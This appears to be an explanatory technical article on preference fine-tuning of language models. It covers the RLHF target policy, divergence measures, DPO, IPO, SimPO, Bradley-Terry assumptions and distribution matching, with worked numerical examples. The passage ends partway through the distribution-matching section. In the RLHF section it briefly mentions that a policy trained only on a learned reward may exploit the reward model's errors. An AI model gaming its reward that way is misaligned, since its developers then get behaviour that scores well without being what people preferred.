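# Distribution-matching and pairwise objectives in preference fine-tuning

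## What is preference fine-tuning, and where do distributions come into it?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. The model can already write fluent text, and its developers want to make it more likely to give the answers people prefer. They collect judgements, from people or another model, about which of two responses to a prompt is better, and adjust the language model to fit those judgements.

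Fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce the value of a loss function. A pairwise loss depends on the model only through a comparison of the two responses in each pair, and it falls as the better response gains probability relative to the worse one. A distribution-level loss uses a measure of the difference between two whole probability distributions. Researchers use the label "distribution-level" for several quite different things, so it helps to ask which two distributions each method compares and why.

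### From a language model to a reward model

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the prompt and on the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{L}\pi(y^k\mid x,\,y^{<k}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $L$ its length in tokens. For any one prompt, then, the model amounts to a probability distribution over every response it could possibly write. Researchers borrow a word from reinforcement learning and call the model in training the policy.

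Before training on preferences, developers usually train the model with supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of good example responses. They keep a frozen copy of the resulting model, called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and start the policy from the same weights.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way of collecting preferences. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to a prompt, and a human labeller picks the better one. This yields a preference pair: a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Such relative judgements are often easier to get than expert demonstrations. Many developers instead reuse a public set of pairs, whose responses may come from another model.

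From a pair one learns which response won, and nothing about how clearly it won. To get from wins to scores, most methods in this area assume the Bradley-Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. In its original form, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, restate, each item has a positive strength, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward $r$ turns this into

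$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal reward each win half the time. A response wins 73% of the time if its reward is one unit higher than the other's, and 95% of the time if it is three units higher.

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, identify two assumptions in the Bradley-Terry model. The first is that only the difference in reward matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. The second is that preferences are transitive, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. People break both assumptions. They sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because a different quality decides each comparison. No reward function can reproduce such a cycle, so any method based on Bradley-Terry has this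 error, whether its loss is pairwise or distributional.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the pairs, so training maximizes the probability of the labellers' choices under the Bradley-Terry model. Then the policy generates its own responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to score higher.

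### The RLHF objective and its target

The policy does not chase reward alone. For each prompt, RLHF maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

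There are two common reasons for penalising distance from the reference model. The reward model is only an estimate, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a policy trained only to maximise the learned reward may exploit the reward model's mistakes. Staying near the reference model keeps the policy among responses that the reward model can score accurately. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy could collapse onto a single high-reward answer. In a typical implementation, the policy receives the reward once, at the end of the response, and the penalty at each token, based on the difference between its log-probability and the reference model's.

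This objective has an exact solution on paper. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on RLHF, goes through the algebra slowly, and it is worth following because it shows where distributions enter. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into the average of $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Since $r=\beta\log\exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm, which leaves

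$$-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right].$$

The denominator is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$. These products do not add up to one, so they do not yet form a distribution. Dividing by their sum, $Z(x)$, fixes that and gives the target policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

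In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, maximising the objective is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the policy to $\pi^*$. In this sense, ordinary RLHF already matches distributions. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself.

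A made-up case shows what $\beta$ does. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Target policy, β = 5 | 54% | 33% | 13% |
| Target policy, β = 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| Target policy, β = 0.5 | 7% | 27% | 66% |

The target stays close to the reference model when $\beta$ is large. As $\beta$ gets smaller, more of the probability goes to the best-scoring response, though the others always keep some.

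$Z(x)$ is easy to compute for three responses but infeasible for a real model, because the sum runs over all possible responses, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ responses of just 20 tokens, and each would need its own reward. Sampling can provide an estimate, since $Z(x)$ is also the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over responses from the reference model. But rare responses with high reward can dominate that average. In the bottom row of the table, the response that the reference model writes one time in ten accounts for two thirds of the sum. Wang and colleagues warn that such estimates may both require a lot of computation and be highly variable.

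Dividing $\pi^*(y_w\mid x)$ by $\pi^*(y_l\mid x)$ cancels $Z(x)$, so we can still compare two responses without knowing it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known pairwise loss, relies on this cancellation.

### Measuring the difference between two distributions

KL is one member of a larger family, the f-divergences. Each member starts from a convex function $f$, the generator, with $f(1)=0$. It takes the ratio of the two probabilities for each response, applies $f$, and averages over one of the distributions:

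$$D_f(p,q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[f\!\left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)\right].$$

If $p$ and $q$ agree everywhere, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. In the table below, $p$ is the policy, $q$ is a fixed distribution (the target policy or the reference model), and $m$ is the midpoint $(p+q)/2$.

| Divergence | Generator $f(u)$ | Written out |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $u\log u$ | $\sum p\log(p/q)$ |
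| Forward KL | $-\log u$ | $\sum q\log(q/p)$ |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\tfrac12\big[u\log u-(u+1)\log\tfrac{u+1}{2}\big]$ | $\tfrac12\sum p\log(p/m)+\tfrac12\sum q\log(q/m)$ |
| Chi-squared | $(u-1)^2$ | $\sum (p-q)^2/q$ |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert u-1\rvert$ | $\tfrac12\sum\lvert p-q\rvert$ |

Reverse KL averages over the policy, so it becomes infinite if the policy can produce an output that has zero probability under the fixed distribution. Forward KL averages over the fixed distribution, so it becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to an output that the fixed distribution can produce. This is why reverse KL is usually called "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mode-covering".

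Papers differ in how they name and scale these divergences. *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) swaps the names "forward KL" and "reverse KL" relative to their use here, so its "reverse KL" has the generator $-\log u$. Wang and colleagues list a Jensen-Shannon generator without the factor of one half, which gives twice the usual value. Using their version as a penalty has the same effect as using the usual one with $\beta$ doubled.

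All five measures compare probabilities one response (or one token) at a time, without accounting for whether two responses resemble each other. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a model that describes a picture of a small cat by choosing among "cat", "kitten", "dog" and "table". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference model gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.2. One policy moves the 0.8 to "kitten" and another moves it to "table". The "kitten" policy is closer in meaning to the reference, but total variation is 0.8 for both policies, Jensen-Shannon is about 0.55 for both, and the other three measures are infinite for both.

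A Wasserstein distance separates them. It needs a cost $c(y,y')$ for moving a unit of probability from $y$ to $y'$, and it considers every coupling, meaning every plan $P$ for turning one distribution into the other. An entry $P(y,y')$ is the amount that moves from $y$ to $y'$. The amounts leaving each $y$ add up to its probability in the first distribution, and the amounts arriving at each $y'$ add up to its probability in the second. The distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

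$$W(p,q)=\min_{P}\sum_{y,y'}P(y,y')\,c(y,y').$$

Suppose moving probability between "cat" and "kitten" costs 1 per unit, moving it between "dog" and either of them costs 4, moving it from any other word to "table" costs 10, and leaving it in place costs 0. For the "kitten" policy, the cheapest plan leaves "dog" alone and moves 0.8 from "cat" to "kitten", at a cost of 0.8. A plan that sent the "dog" probability to "kitten" and refilled "dog" from "cat" would cost 2.2. For the "table" policy, the cheapest plan costs 8. The tenfold difference between the two policies comes entirely from the per-unit costs, which someone has to choose.

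### What the measures are for

Published methods put these measures to work in four places:

- To measure the distance from the policy to the target policy, Han and colleagues take an f-divergence between rescaled versions of the two and train the policy to shrink it.
- As the penalty for leaving the reference model, Wang and colleagues replace reverse KL with other f-divergences, and Na and colleagues replace it with a smoothed Wasserstein distance between next-token distributions.
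- To compare chosen with rejected responses, Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, set the distribution of rewards among the chosen responses against the distribution among the rejected ones, with no need for the responses to come in pairs.
- To protect against shifts in the preference data, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, consider every data distribution within a set Wasserstein or KL distance of the one behind the training data, and train the policy for the worst of them.

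Na, Melnyk and Xu and their respective colleagues all use optimal transport, the theory behind Wasserstein distances, but they apply it to different things. Na et al. transport next-token probability, Melnyk et al. transport reward, and Xu et al. transport labelled training examples.

The effect of choosing a particular divergence also depends on what it is used for. Every f-divergence between the policy and a fixed target reaches zero when the two match, so the choice matters only because real policies fall short of the target. Changing the penalty for leaving the reference model has a larger effect, because it generally changes the target itself. In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) draw this contrast between the methods of Wang's and Han's groups.

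### How researchers score the results

Most comparisons report a win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's response to an opponent's response to the same prompt. The judge is usually a strong language model. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the opponent. In a dialogue test by Kim and colleagues, with GPT-4 as judge, a DPO-trained model beat its supervised starting point 71.5% of the time but beat the dataset's preferred responses 48.5% of the time.

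Two public benchmarks each compare every model against a fixed opponent. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and opponent. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and an older GPT-4 as opponent. Model judges tend to favour longer answers, so AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the difference in length. Model judges also have known limits on creative and value-laden tasks, and Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, cite these limits as a reason to treat their own judge-based scores as supplementary evidence.

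A win rate typically uses one response per prompt, so it doesn't penalize a model that gives the same excellent answer every time. Diversity measures can detect this repetition, mostly by drawing several responses to the same prompt.

Entropy is the average of $-\log\pi$ over the policy's own output, and it is higher when the policy spreads its probability more widely. Self-BLEU compares the model's own responses with each other using BLEU, which scores the overlap in short word sequences between two texts, so a high value means low diversity. Distinct-1 is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It tends to fall as responses get longer because common words recur, so Karouzos and colleagues use a version that divides by the number of different words (and longer sequences) expected by chance in a text of that length.

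Word counts don't show when two responses say the same thing in different words, so researchers compare meanings with an embedding model, which turns each response into a vector. Responses with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The embedding distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, averaged over all pairs of responses. A value near 0 means that the responses all have nearly the same meaning.

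The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, turns such similarities into an effective number of different responses. For $n$ responses, one fills an $n\times n$ table $K$ with their pairwise similarities, finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$, which are never negative and add up to one, and computes

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

The score is 1 when all the responses are identical and $n$ when they are all completely dissimilar. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) classifies it as a "distribution-based" measure, but the distribution is over eigenvalues and is unrelated to a target policy or a reference model.

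The Vendi score keeps growing as responses become more varied, whereas the average distance levels off. If a large sample divides evenly into two, four or eight completely unrelated kinds of response, the average distance rises from about 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.88, while the Vendi score rises from 2 to 4 to 8. Karouzos and colleagues caution against treating agreement between the two measures as independent confirmation when both use the same embeddings.

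Measures of wording and measures of meaning can also move in opposite directions. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that one family of models used more varied wording by the end of training but wrote stories that were more alike. The length-corrected word measure rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 at the end of training, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

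## What does a pairwise loss such as DPO learn?

DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from RLHF's target-policy formula, which gives the policy for a given reward. They solved that formula for the reward, so the reward can be written in terms of the policy.

### From the target policy to a loss

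Taking logarithms of both sides of the target-policy formula gives

$$\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x),$$

and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term is the implicit reward of the target policy. The second is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference between two rewards:

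$$P(y_w\text{ beats }y_l\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and maximises the probability of the choices that the labellers made. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad m=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

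where $m$ is the margin. It takes four numbers per pair: the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference model. Lambert writes the whole loss in four lines of code.

Writing the reward as a log-ratio loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that any reward takes the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ once we add, for each prompt, the constant that makes $Z(x)=1$.

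The DPO loss contains no divergence between two whole distributions. RLHF's KL penalty survives only in the reference probabilities inside the margin.

### How hard each pair pulls

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

A training step moves against this gradient, so the bracket pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The pair's weight, $\sigma(-m)$, is the probability that the rejected response would be preferred, according to the policy's implicit rewards. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has weight 0.5. A pair with a margin of 2 has weight 0.12, and a pair at −2 has weight 0.88, so training concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong.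 Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weights and found that it could make the language model degenerate.

Getting a pair "right", though, means only that the margin is positive: the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one are higher than they were in the reference model (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*). The rejected response may still be the more probable of the two. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that in their own DPO-trained models, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. Both responses may even have become less probable than they were in the reference model, provided the rejected one fell further.

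### What the optimum fixes

Suppose a share $p$ of judges prefers response A to response B, and there are enough judgements to measure $p$ exactly. The best margin is the one that makes $\sigma(m)$ equal to $p$, which is $m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Dividing by $\beta$ and taking exponentials gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

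At DPO's optimum, the policy's odds between two responses equal the reference odds times the preference odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. Kim and colleagues state the optimum in this form, which needs neither a reward model nor $Z(x)$, and derive a family of other losses (the Bregman losses) with the same optimum. The odds between every pair of responses determine the whole distribution, so a policy that satisfies the formula for all pairs is the target policy.

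If a reference model gives A and B equal probability and 70% of judges prefer A, the preference odds are 7 to 3. With $\beta=1$, the policy produces A and B in that same ratio. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula raises 7/3 to the tenth power, which makes the odds about 4,780 to 1, so the policy almost never produces B even though 30% of judges preferred it.

The same power also magnifies measurement errors. If the true share is 75% rather than 70%, the odds at $\beta=0.1$ are about 59,000 to 1. Even a 51% majority, which one could not distinguish from a tie with a modest sample, becomes a split of about 60/40.

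The reference odds matter just as much. Suppose the reference model writes B a thousand times as often as A, and 70% of judges still prefer A. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy writes B about 430 times as often as A. With $\beta=0.1$, it writes A nearly five times as often as B. A developer who wants to reverse a strong tendency of the reference model therefore needs a small $\beta$, but a small $\beta$ also nearly eliminates the minority's answer when the reference model writes both answers equally often.

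### What finite data leave open

The formula describes the target policy if it holds for every pair of responses. A dataset contains only some pairs, and each one constrains a single ratio. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C one third each, and the judges have compared only A with B, again splitting 70 to 30. With $\beta=1$, all of these policies have the same, lowest possible DPO loss:

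| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 46.7% | 20% | 33.3% |
| Policy 2 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Policy 3 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 99% |

If the data compares A with B and B with C, the loss also determines the ratio of A's probability to C's. But many datasets have only two responses per prompt, so the loss fixes one ratio and doesn't constrain the probabilities of other responses. In a real network, all responses share the same parameters, so training on one pair changes those probabilities too. How they change depends on the network and the optimiser.

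Proofs that DPO reaches its target rely on assumptions that rule out this problem. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that the log-ratio is the only form of reward with which preference training recovers the target policy. The proof assumes that the dataset covers all possible responses and that a particular relation holds between the sources of the chosen and rejected responses.

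*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) explains that, because of this gap, a training step can lower both the loss and the win rate. The step can improve the ordering of a pair in the data while moving probability to a bad response that the data do not contain. The paper therefore advises developers to choose among saved versions of a model by win rate, not by DPO loss. Generating fresh pairs from the policy during training would narrow the gap but not close it, because the DPO loss measures how well the policy predicts the judges' choices, not how often its responses win.

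### Hard labels and infinite margins

So far $p$ has been a number between 0 and 1, but in most datasets each pair has only one label, so the observed share is 100% for the winner, whatever the true share. Adding judges improves the estimate slowly. If 80% of people prefer A, three judges will still all choose A about half the time.

When every label on a pair agrees, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero. It is 0.127 at a margin of 2, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. With $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 5 means that the odds of the winning response over the losing one are $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$, times what they were under the reference model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimal policy in this case gives the losing response zero probability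 for every value of $\beta$, even though $\beta$ is meant to keep the policy near the reference model.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) extend this to a whole dataset in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model can set the probability of each response separately. Any policy that gives every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response a probability above zero then minimises the DPO loss. Such a policy can put nearly all its probability on text that appears nowhere in the data. A larger $\beta$ can slow the approach to such a policy but cannot change which policies minimise the loss.

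How much this matters depends on how far training goes. Real language models cannot set each probability separately, and developers usually stop training long before any margin becomes enormous. Stopping early then keeps the policy close to the reference model, as $\beta$ was meant to do. Standard RLHF has a different safeguard. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, reward models underfit the labels in practice, so their scores stay finite and the policy trained on those scores stays closer to the reference model. Fisch and colleagues restore that safeguard in pairwise training by first fitting a reward model, then training the policy so that its margins match the differences between the reward model's scores. This did about as well as earlier methods on unbiased preference data and better than DPO on deliberately biased data.

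### IPO: a margin with a ceiling

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the infinite margins to the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which have no upper limit. On that scale, a rise in win probability from 98% to 99% counts for as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, and certainty counts for infinitely much. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the win probability itself:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[p(y\text{ beats }\mu)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

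Here $\mu$ is the distribution the dataset's responses came from, and $p(y\text{ beats }\mu)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a response drawn from it. The KL term compares the policy with the reference model, as in RLHF. Only the reward is different, so the optimum is again the reference model reweighted by $\exp(p(y\text{ beats }\mu)/\beta)$. Since win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's odds between two responses differ from the reference odds by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$.

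This objective also reduces to a loss on pairs. In terms of the margin, and up to a constant factor, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(m-\tfrac12\big)^2\Big].$$

The original IPO paper states the target as a log-ratio of $1/(2\beta)$, which is equivalent to a margin of $\tfrac12$. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, while IPO's is lowest at $\tfrac12$ and rises beyond it. If judges disagree about a pair, some labels pull IPO's margin towards $+\tfrac12$ and others towards $-\tfrac12$, and the margin settles at their weighted average. For a 70/30 split, that is $0.7\times\tfrac12-0.3\times\tfrac12=0.2$.

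With an even reference model and only two responses, the optimal policies write A this often:

| Judges who prefer A | β | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 70% | 55% |
| 70% | 0.1 | 99.98% | 88% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 100% | 99.3% |

The same $\beta$ has a different strength in the two methods, because IPO's rewards span a range of 1 and DPO's have no fixed range. IPO generally needs a smaller $\beta$ to move the policy as far as DPO does. The rows for unanimous judges show the real difference, which is that $\beta$ has an effect there in IPO but not in DPO.

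Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this in a toy experiment with three possible responses and one label for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on the top response at every $\beta$ they tried. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference model when $\beta$ was large.

IPO does not solve the problem of unseen responses. Its loss also depends on the policy only through a ratio, and *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss does not control how far each probability moves from the reference model. The three policies in the earlier example would also have the same loss as each other under IPO, though with a different ratio of A to B.

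According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), because IPO's target is fixed, a policy can reach zero loss on a pair and still assign the rejected response a higher probability, if the reference model favoured that response strongly enough. With $\beta=0.1$, this happens when the reference model gives the rejected response more than about 148 times the probability of the chosen one.

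IPO's optimum also depends on which responses people compared, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows. If two good responses are mostly compared with terrible ones, each wins nearly every time. Their average win probabilities are then almost equal, so IPO barely separates them, even if one is clearly better than the other. DPO's target does not depend on the comparisons in this way, provided the Bradley-Terry model holds and the data cover every response.

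### SimPO: no reference model

SimPO, the loss that Meng and colleagues propose, drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right],$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response in tokens and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. This saves the memory and computation that a reference model takes. It also ties the score to the probabilities that the model actually uses when it writes, so a chosen response that scores higher really is more probable per token. Dividing by length matters a good deal. Without it, Meng and colleagues found, the model drifted towards longer and worse responses.

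SimPO's recommended settings are a $\beta$ of 2 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5. This $\beta$ is not comparable with DPO's, which multiplies a log-ratio for the whole response. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ reaches zero when the geometric mean probability of the chosen response's tokens is about 1.65 times that of the rejected response's tokens. Unlike IPO's loss, which is lowest at its target, SimPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows past $\gamma$, so unanimous labels still push the scores apart without limit.

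SimPO's loss also does nothing to keep the policy near its starting point, and it has no target policy in the RLHF sense. Meng and colleagues instead rely on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the policy close, and report that the KL divergence from the reference model stayed low in practice. In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, SimPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.1% for DPO and 11.8% for IPO, so any theoretical advantage of IPO did not appear in these results.

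### Objections to the Bradley-Terry model

DPO's derivation depends on the Bradley-Terry model, and using a separate reward model would not remove that dependence. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model have the same optimal policy even when people's preferences violate Bradley-Terry assumptions, provided a finite best-fitting reward exists.

The Bradley-Terry model restricts the strength of preferences as well as their order. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 77.8% of the time, as Zhang and Ranganath calculate. If the true figure is 65%, the model is wrong even though the ordering is consistent. Wills and colleagues test for this by adding the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. Under Bradley-Terry the sum is always zero, but in this example it is 0.63. They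 average the square of this sum over random triples of responses and prove that, when no preference or prediction is too close to certainty, this average determines a lower bound on the excess DPO loss that holds however large the network is.

Cyclic preferences violate the model's assumptions more visibly, and they can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. The review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three people. One ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

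No loss can make a policy reproduce this cycle, because a policy gives each response a single probability, so its log-ratios around the cycle always sum to zero. Changing the loss can only change how the policy compromises between the three preferences. If the data compare all three pairs equally often, DPO's best fit gives the answers equal rewards and leaves the policy the same as the reference model. IPO gives the same result because each answer wins half the time on average, even though its objective doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model.

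Another approach is to train a preference model, which takes two responses together and predicts the winner, and then search for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, with no penalty for leaving the reference model, that policy writes each answer one third of the time. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes preference models of this kind that can represent cycles, using computation that grows only in proportion to the number of responses. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that IPO becomes equivalent to Nash-MD, an algorithm for finding such equilibria, when the policy generates its own pairs during training.

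Whether cycles justify the extra machinery depends on what causes them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the building of a large preference dataset, lists near ties between answers that differ mainly in style, subjective tasks with several defensible answers, and disagreement between groups of annotators. The paper keeps Bradley-Terry as a smooth approximation, and corrects or gives less weight to labels that create cycles and contradict a trusted reward model. This seems reasonable for near ties, since their order matters little. But when a cycle comes from groups who want different things, correcting a label means overruling one of the groups.

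Mixed populations are a problem even without a preference cycle. A 70/30 split might mean that everyone wavers between A and B, or that 70% of people always want A and 30% always want B. DPO and IPO treat the two cases identically, and at $\beta=0.1$ DPO nearly eliminates the minority's answer in both. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify such hidden groups, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. Changing the pairwise loss cannot supply that information, so addressing this objection requires different data.

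## How is a model trained towards a stated target distribution?

In distribution matching, a developer specifies a target distribution, the policy generates responses, and training reduces a divergence between the policy and the target. This is more direct than DPO, which constrains the policy only through ratios between responses in the data. Researchers used distribution matching before DPO existed, mostly to control the topic or tone of small models.

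### Writing down the target

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, start from a condition on the model's output as a whole. A developer might want every text to be about sport, or half of all biographies to be about women. Many distributions meet such a condition, and the method picks the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model, averaging over the candidate distribution. It usually has the form

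$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(y)\Big),$$

where each $\phi_i$ is a feature of the text (for instance, 1 if the biography is about a woman and 0 otherwise) and $\lambda_i$ is its weight. To find the weights, Khalifa and colleagues sample from the original model, reweight the samples by the exponential, and adjust the $\lambda_i$ until the reweighted averages reach the desired values.

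With a single yes-or-no feature, one can calculate $\lambda$ by hand. The original model in the experiment wrote about women in 7.4% of biographies. To reach 50%, each of those biographies must become 12.5 times as probable relative to the others, so $\lambda$ is about 2.5. If every text has to meet the condition, the target is the original distribution with the failing texts removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1.

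This target has the same form as the RLHF target, with $\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i$ in place of $r/\beta$. Here the strengths $\lambda_i$ follow from a stated goal, such as 50%, whereas in RLHF the developer has to choose $\beta$. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) describes $\beta$ as having no clear meaning.

A formula for the target does not give a way to sample from it, so Khalifa and colleagues train a policy to match it by minimising the forward KL. This divergence is an average over the target, so they draw texts from a proposal $q$, a frozen copy of the policy, and multiply each text's contribution by $\pi^*(y)/q(y)$. This importance weight corrects for sampling from $q$ instead of the target. Whenever the current policy gets closer to the target than $q$ is, a copy of it becomes the new proposal.

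The trained model wrote about women in roughly 36% of biographies, well short of 50%. In another test, with four goals at once, the share of biographies about scientists rose from 1.5% to 20% and the share about artists from about 10% to 32%, against a goal of 40% for each. The shares for business and sports ended within two percentage points of their 10% goals.

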